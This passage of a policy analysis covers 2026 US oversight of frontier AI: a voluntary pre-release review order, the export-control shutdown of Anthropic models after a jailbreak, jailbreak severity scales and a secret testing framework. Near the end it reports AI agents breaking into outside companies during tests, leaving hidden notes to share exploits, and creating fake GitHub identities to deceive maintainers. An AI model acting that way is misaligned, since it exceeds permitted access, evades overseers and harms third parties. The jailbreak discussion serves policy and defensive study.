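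Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot look up whether its model is covered and will probably have to ask, as the law firm Latham & Watkins advised its clients. Secrecy also keeps hackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. Nguyen pointed out that a model that looks unremarkable alone can become a strong hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. A benchmark that tests only the model could therefore miss the danger, while one that tries to cover every combination could overwhelm the few people able to run it.

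Section 3(b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. Under the text published in the Federal Register, access can last up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

The 30 days of government access come before a model's release to partners, which may be weeks or months before its public release, if it has one. Many news reports got this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* and WIRED both wrote that the government would see models before their public release. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview only to partners, on April 7. Under the order, the government could have had that model from March 8, whereas under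 the rule the news reports described, the 30 days would never have started.

The government can therefore get a model much more than 30 days before the public. If a company gives partners a model 60 days before its public release, officials could have it 90 days before release. The order does not set a length for the partner stage. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could also offer the government a single day.

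Trump did not define "trusted partners" or say how the government and a developer should settle a disagreement over a partner. He also did not say what should happen if testers find a model dangerous. Officials can warn the developer and prepare their own defences, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

**No licensing (section 3(c)).** Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws, including the export rules that Commerce used against Fable 5 ten days later. Sacks praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), but that overstates the clause.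 Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring it.

In section 4, Trump instructs prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted break-ins, expressly including those by hackers who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data that they or others later use for a crime. The instruction creates no new offence and, unlike the tasks in sections 2 and 3, has no deadline.

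### Welcomed by companies, and too weak for others

Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI also welcomed it. Both companies had reasons to prefer this scheme to the alternatives, since they were already sharing models with CAISI and cooperation might prevent stricter rules. WIRED reported that the signing also allowed Bessent to explore talks with China about a similar framework, an effort that had been on hold while the White House argued over its own policy.

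Critics who wanted the order to go further thought it would change little. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the five companies with CAISI agreements already let the government test their models before release. On this view, the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. The criticism is fair about access, but it gives too little weight to the classified benchmark and the choice of partners, neither of which appeared in the published descriptions of CAISI's agreements.

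Some of Trump's supporters had asked for much more. Before the cancelled signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured tests before release, and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but Mitchell cited a separate poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 82 per cent of voters favoured required early access.

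Ferren doubted that even a well-run review would gain much time before rivals caught up. He added that ransomware gangs may still find buying stolen passwords cheaper than having a model develop a new attack.

### Fear of favouritism, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Other critics worried that the order gave officials too much discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction and approved of its voluntary design. But he told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the May draft, had warned that a role in choosing partners would let officials pick winners and losers.

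The fear comes largely from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on barring its use for domestic surveillance and in autonomous weapons, limits the Pentagon considered unacceptable. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems. The label effectively blacklisted the company, even though the dispute was over contract terms.

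The government's later conduct was not very consistent with the label. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement, Ferren wrote, and officials credited a targeting system that includes Claude with cutting the time needed to choose targets in Iran from days to minutes. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt Anthropic's newer models.

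Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the designation later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The company therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts during the litigation, though it could work with other agencies. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump signed the June order.

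The order gives Londoño's argument some support, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and its director works under Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic. There was also some sign of unequal treatment before the order. Kahn cited press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic, on national security grounds, from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Officials might have had undisclosed reasons, such as differences in the two companies' safeguards.

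On paper, the order gives officials few ways to punish a company. Designating a model as covered imposes no duty on its developer, and a developer that dislikes the government's choice of partners can decline to take part. Pressure would have to come from outside the order, through contracts or other laws. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation for releasing a model without the government's approval, and that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon had shown them how far the administration would go.

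## June 12 to July 9, 2026: the government restricts models already released or about to be

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed his order, before agencies had set up the review scheme it called for. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that officials had told the company this release would be the first test of the order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times of the June 9 release date and that officials had not objected.

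Both products ran on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. It set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that even a jailbreak that got past them might produce only low-risk help. Anthropic said that its own staff, the American and British governments and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking tasks.

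### A warning from Amazon

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over who could use the company's earlier Mythos model. Several weeks before the June release, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get access. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

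In the days after the release, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a different version from Politico, whose source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, so its concern was probably sincere, but that is not evidence that the flaw was serious. At least five other companies called officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning.

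### Friday, June 12

The two sides disagree about how the day began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that the company had at first said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

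Amodei then argued his case in calls with Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross. He said Amazon had found a narrow bypass and had not defeated the safeguards as a whole. According to IAPP, citing Politico, the officials were not persuaded because they thought Amazon's findings were sufficient proof. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline would have expired. It said the company needed an individual licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and applied until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, although he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence work, according to The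 Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for everyone.

The letter was poorly suited to the problem Amazon had reported, because a jailbreak works equally well for American criminals, whom the letter did not affect. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. The earlier dispute over foreign partners may explain why Lutnick included it. An official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

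### The negotiations

On Saturday Sacks published the administration's account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the government had acted reluctantly, and he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

On Sunday, June 14, more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, published a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic's senior technical staff arrived in Washington the same day and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended without an agreement. On Wednesday Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside the president. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter"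 in regulating AI.

Politico reported on June 18 that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Mythos partners waited longer because Anthropic and officials were still working out how to widen access.

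### Was the shutdown proportionate?

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the controls by pausing access or moving to fix the flaw. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had not told it what to fix.

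Officials also complained that Anthropic had praised Trump's order and then released Fable 5 without waiting for the government's new process, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. This complaint is weak, because the order was voluntary and the agencies' deadlines for setting up the process were still weeks away. Officials might fairly have expected Anthropic to wait until they were ready, but in these accounts neither side says that officials asked for this before June 9.

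The more important disagreement is about what the jailbreak let people do. Administration officials believed it gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and urgent action made sense. Anthropic said the finding involved a few minor, already known flaws and that the model had done only routine defensive work. Its tests on weaker models support this, though the company ran them itself.

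Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the model had done what defenders need it to do. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and signed the experts' letter, so she was not neutral, but her firm handles reports of software flaws. The officials quoted in the press gave no example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not.

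Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would have strengthened the case for acting quickly. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published that same month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, which is part of Lutnick's department. Vassilev showed that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A workable standard therefore has to specify how hard a jailbreak must be to find and how much damage it may allow.

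By that standard Fable 5 later did well. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using combinations of publicly known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

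| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had improved its safeguards, so the result is only indirect evidence about the safeguards in place on June 12. An attacker with a new technique might also do better than one using public techniques. An official had told Axios that the government was not restricting other companies' models because they fell below the level of ability that Mythos had reached. Weak safeguards on a less capable model may matter less than a small gap in the safeguards of a stronger one. But by the official's reasoning, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is a national security problem only if it gives access to abilities above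 that level, and there is little public evidence that Amazon's jailbreak did.

### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said the classifier also blocks more harmless programming work than before. The government accepted a fix that almost always works against one technique, which is a much lower standard than requiring safeguards nobody can bypass.

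According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which officials had treated as an emergency two weeks earlier.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any model that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and to assign staff to help test it. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and join the Treasury's clearinghouse. It offered computing power for government testing. The company did not say how many days of access officials would get or who would decide which models qualified.

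These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its best products were offline and it was preparing to go public. Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could have threatened the share sale. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. On June 12, Anthropic had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with transparent and fair procedures.

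### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to settle partly because companies and officials had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft scale, written with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four questions:

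- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to reveal one unknown flaw in the software of a common hospital pump. The model's answer would help even an expert, so the researcher gives the jailbreak 3 out of 4 for capability gain. It scores 0 for breadth because it works only on that flaw, and 1 for ease of weaponization because it needs skilled prompting and many attempts. The researcher has told only the developer, so it scores 0 for discoverability, and the total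 is 4.

The reviewer may then raise the level, because a serious flaw in widely used equipment can justify a strong response even if the jailbreak is narrow, but may not go below the calculated level. If someone posts the technique online, discoverability rises to its maximum and the total goes up. If a free model released a month later finds the same flaw when anyone asks, capability gain falls to 0 and the scoring stops there. The jailbreak then drops to CJS-0 however many people know about it, even though the jailbroken model behaves exactly as before.

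The capability question is a test of marginal risk. If weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the jailbreak rates CJS-0. That rating would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour on the basis of its own tests, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. Resilient Cyber argued that a scale owned by the companies it rates would have a credibility problem, and that a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, should run it. It also objected that the scale leaves out what the model is connected to. A jailbreak matters much more if the model can operate a company's live systems than if it answers questions for a shop's customers.

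In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a similar scale that scores each of four parts from 0 to 3. Neither scale specifies when a government should act. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on its scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

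### GPT-5.6 and "picking the customers"

During the Fable 5 talks, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff on June 24 that complying was the best way to get the model to everyone soon, according to The Information.

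OpenAI announced three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, on June 26, the day the American Mythos partners regained access. About 20 organisations could use it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration approved customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. Officials reportedly thought a staggered launch would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model.

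Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment. OpenAI's description was legally accurate, since it had received no order. But two weeks earlier the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, failed to persuade it, and imposed export controls the same day. A person familiar with that episode had told Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

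Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. Tests can be the same for every developer, whereas a list of approved customers gives some businesses a better tool than their competitors have. Critics of Trump's order had already warned of favouritism, and outsiders cannot check for it if the names and criteria are secret. But a government that wants hospitals or power companies to patch first has to choose who gets access, and a developer choosing alone might favour its biggest customers. Publishing the criteria would meet much of Altman's objection. OpenAI also said the process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including defenders, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

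OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days of limited access. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

### What the pause cost and what it gained

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its release, so few customers had probably come to depend on it, and the company's other models stayed available. But those who had adopted it lost access on a Friday evening with no notice. The shutdown did more damage to foreign confidence in American suppliers than to customers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat,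 another member of parliament and a former security minister, argued that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons".

These politicians were reacting within two days, and their complaints don't prove that any country changed its suppliers. Still, the shutdown undercut the administration's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that a government that would so abruptly remove the country's best models from all foreign use had lost interest in the strategy behind that programme. Microsoft had made a similar objection to Biden's chip caps. The letter gave foreign customers more reason to worry than those caps had, because it cut off even Britain and Japan, which Biden's rule had favoured.

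According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), the experts who signed the letter called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason while adversaries were advancing rapidly. They also said the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The second point weakens the first, since defenders lose less if they can get similar results from other models. The government's position had the reverse problem, because if Mythos 5 really was far ahead of everything else, taking it from American defenders for two weeks was a serious loss.

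The signatories also warned that Chinese models were only months behind. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops technology development would leave the United States behind, and that criminals do not care about export rules. In an 18-day interruption, China catching up was a smaller danger than foreign buyers starting to choose models that Washington cannot switch off.

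In return, the government got a classifier against one technique and Anthropic's promises of early access. It also gained 18 days to protect its own systems, only slightly longer than the average patch had taken in Project Glasswing, so officials could have fixed some flaws they already knew about, but not much more.

Anthropic could have trained the classifier with the model still online, though the two sides dispute whether it was willing to. On the afternoon of June 12, officials had an alarming report from a company that knew the model well, calls from several other companies, and no independent test of how much the jailbreak added. A pause of a few days would have been defensible, and CAISI could have used it to repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The case for keeping the controls another two weeks is much weaker. Officials had a similar chance to test GPT-5.6 at its launch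 without taking it away from existing users, but almost all defenders had to wait 13 days for access.

The episode may also make companies less willing to share what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI developers from being open with the government about their models. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Some regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

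## July to September 2026: the classified testing framework and the choice of who gets access

On July 14, officials announced the software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. They finished the framework for early access to new models by its August 1 deadline but kept its text secret.

### Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. At the launch, officials declined to name the participating companies, Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. They also had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

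Suppose an engineer at a water company uses an AI model to scan a free software library and finds a flaw. Gold Eagle takes in her report, checks that the flaw is real and merges the report with any others about it. If the report meets CISA's disclosure standards, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate flaw disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Someone then has to write a patch, and Gold Eagle is meant to quickly send the validated information to software vendors, system operators and federal agencies.

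Merging duplicates helps because many organisations now use similar models to search the same popular software for flaws. If 40 of them find the same flaw, a volunteer maintainer may have to read 40 reports. But the main bottleneck in Project Glasswing was writing patches, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix flaws. A senior official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers was working on fixes. How much this helps depends on the team's size.

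The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritize flaws, but it gave no count of reports received or flaws fixed. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they saw some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the 2015 law that protects them when they share information about flaws was due to lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended it (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*).

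### Who chooses the early users

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the newest models early. Two people familiar with the matter told the network that officials were taking over a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had made themselves, through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. One of them said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

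A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

Government records support much of CNBC's account. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in October, responding to a lawsuit, officials listed 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that identified partners "cleared" for early access to a model. Clearing partners is different from approving a release, so the first part of the denial may be accurate. But if officials cleared the early users, companies did not decide the scope of a release entirely by themselves.

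Officials said they took the partner names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that companies proposed names and officials checked them. Their account does not show how many names officials rejected, so it is unclear whether the check was a formality or a real choice.

CNBC's source was probably wrong to say that Gold Eagle itself would approve access. Trump's order put the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners in separate sections, and lawyers writing in National Law Review treated them as separate programmes.

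The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to some American organisations, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether the framework itself prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The British institute published its tests of Mythos Preview, but nobody has to publish the results of an American review, so a long delay in British testing would also reduce what the public learns.

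### What the framework contains

On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not publicly describe the framework's contents.

Most of the details come from anonymous sources, chiefly in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds details from Politico.

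| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| The government can have a model for up to 30 days before partners get it | Trump's published order |
| The benchmark and threshold for hacking ability are classified | Trump's published order |
| The text is seven pages long and dated July 31 | Government list of withheld records |
| It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks | Anonymous sources, Axios |
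| High-security environments hold the models, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access | Anonymous sources, Axios |
| Companies should submit versions that are nearly ready for release | Anonymous sources, Nolan |
| Developers can keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, during development | Politico, cited by Campus Technology |

The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

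The reported limit on employees' access is also ambiguous. Nolan took it to mean the developer's staff. That would be a large concession, because companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. But Trump's order asked for safeguards against insiders while the government has a model, so the sources may have meant officials and contractors.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework's text was still unpublished, and it was still secret in early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. The group sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but on October 30 the government withheld every document it had found,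 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government withheld 30 documents totaling 60 pages, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August, the White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that officials did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of the text after that.

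By early November officials had not publicly named any covered frontier model. Their list of records refers to partners cleared for "a covered model", which suggests that they were treating at least one as covered. But some of the emails on the list date from June, before the deadline for setting the threshold, so the phrase may not mean that the NSA director had made a formal determination. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Google said in July that it had let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026).

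### The agents that broke into other companies

While officials were finishing the framework, AI developers disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests. OpenAI's models had broken into outside platforms including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed its model's past behaviour and found intrusions into three companies' systems, according to Herald Business.

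OpenAI's case involved agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the breach to early May. Agents in a test involving an unreleased model had trouble completing security tasks under the normal constraints and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and handed off tasks, according to an account summarised by Nolan.

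Anthropic's case seems to have been simpler. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes there. Irregular, an outside company involved in the test, had set it up wrongly and left the model with internet access. Irregular said this was the same type of mistake Anthropic had disclosed, and that Meta's model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

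Government testers had a similar problem in July, when Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

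A House subcommittee asked Altman to brief it in person on the Hugging Face breach. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that they were investigating possible violations of consumer protection law.

### Why the review does not cover a developer's own tests

The framework, as sources describe it, would probably not have prevented these breaches. Its review begins when a developer offers a nearly finished model, at most 30 days before partners get it. If a company finished training a model in May and planned to give it to partners in September, officials might first see it in August, after the company's staff and contractors had been running it for three months. That period can be dangerous because testers often work with the safeguards switched off. Officials might never see experimental versions that the company doesn't release.

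The classified benchmark also measures only part of the danger, because the breaches depended on whether the testers had sealed off the test, watched the agents and could stop them in time. Two companies' models could have identical scores even if one was tested on a closed network and the other on a network accidentally left connected to the internet. A developer could still tighten its controls in response to an early score, but a score from the month before release comes too late to make the earlier tests safer.

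Sources told Axios that the final text did not include a process for reporting incidents to the public. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argued that any threshold, public or classified, should come with incident reporting and checks for significant changes made after a model's main training. Reporting would not have stopped the first breach, but it could help other developers avoid the same mistake.

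### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Publishing detailed hacking tests could help hostile programmers improve their systems, as Campus Technology pointed out. Developers might also stop just below a public threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under BIS's published limits. Defenders also said the framework would keep changing as the technology develops, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). That is a weaker reason, because BIS has revised its chip rules several times and published each version.

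Neither of the first two arguments applies to the procedure. A company planning a launch needs to know whether to allow an extra month, who will hold its model and what happens if testers find something alarming. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

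The large developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an advantage because they had commented on a draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Even the companies invited in August could not scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory.

Outsiders have even less information. A hospital choosing between two models cannot learn which tests either one took or what counted as a pass. Favouritism would also be hard to detect. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner warned that officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The example was hypothetical, and there is no public evidence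 that this has happened. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, also saw a "de facto licensing regime", so the complaint did not come only from Trump's opponents.

The government says it withheld partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists, and doing so protects a real commercial interest. But officials could publish their criteria, the number of partners in each sector and the number of refusals without naming any customers.

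Five Democratic senators proposed a similar compromise on August 3. They asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked which agencies would make decisions and how developers could appeal. This would keep the sensitive tests secret while letting companies plan and outsiders check for unequal treatment.

### Leaving out open models

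The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release, according to Axios' sources. That is sensible for weights already in circulation. A voluntary scheme also would not bring in Chinese developers. One source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that companies take part to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

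These reasons do not justify excluding unreleased American open-weight models. Review before release is especially valuable for them because it is the last chance to act on what testers find.

Smaller developers see a benefit in being excluded from a review that could delay a launch, but they also see a risk that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

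The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. A mandatory wait would put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage, since Chinese competitors could keep releasing models in the meantime. An optional review would avoid most of that harm and give officials some warning about American models, but no warning about Chinese ones.

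## How far ahead the United States is, and what Chinese open-weight models do to controls

Restricting an American model helps only until rivals and criminals can get an equivalent elsewhere, most likely a Chinese open-weight model. To estimate how long that takes, testers usually find the older American model whose scores are closest to a Chinese model's and count the months between the two releases.

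### Estimates of the lead

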